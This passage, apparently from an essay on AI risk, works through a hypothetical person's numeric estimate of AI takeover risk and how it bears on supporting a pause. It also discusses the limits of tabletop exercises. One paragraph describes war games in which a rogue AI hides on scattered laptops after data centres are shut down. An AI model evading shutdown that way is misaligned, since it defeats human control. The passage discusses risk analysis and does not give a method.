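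The difference could change her view of a pause. Suppose a pause would halve the risk of takeover, and she values takeover at 0, a good future without a pause at 100, and a good future after a pause at 90. If we ignore rival countries, pausing is better when the risk without a pause is above about 18%. She would support a pause if she put that risk at 25% and oppose it if she put it at 15%.

She should protect her values in the same way. If the story's ending upset her so much that delay now seems trivial, she might value a good future after a pause at 95 instead of 90. The threshold would fall to about 10%, and she would support a pause even at 15%. She may be right to change that value, perhaps because she had exaggerated how much people would lose by waiting, but a frightening description of takeover is not evidence about the size of that loss.

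### Routes that nobody has thought of

Maya can't write a detailed story about a route that nobody has imagined. Her 4% for "any other route" has to cover such routes as well as the ones she knows about but hasn't listed separately. She can't find out whether 4% is enough by estimating the other rows more carefully.

Asking more people can help. In three or four of the roughly 100 tabletop exercises, the players ended up in much the same unplanned situation. Governments had agreed to shut down most data centres, at least one secret project was carrying on with smuggled chips, and a rogue AI was hiding on scattered laptops. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this had happened "organically". But most of the games began from some version of *AI 2027*, so together they cover only part of what could happen. People who reject that starting point might find routes to takeover, or ways of avoiding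 it, that the players never reached.

The procedure also can't stop Maya from choosing numbers that give the answer she wants, though it makes them easier for others to challenge. Her decision may depend on the row she knows least about, her allowance for other routes. If she raises it from 4% to 8%, the risk of takeover becomes 19%, which is just enough to make her support a pause.
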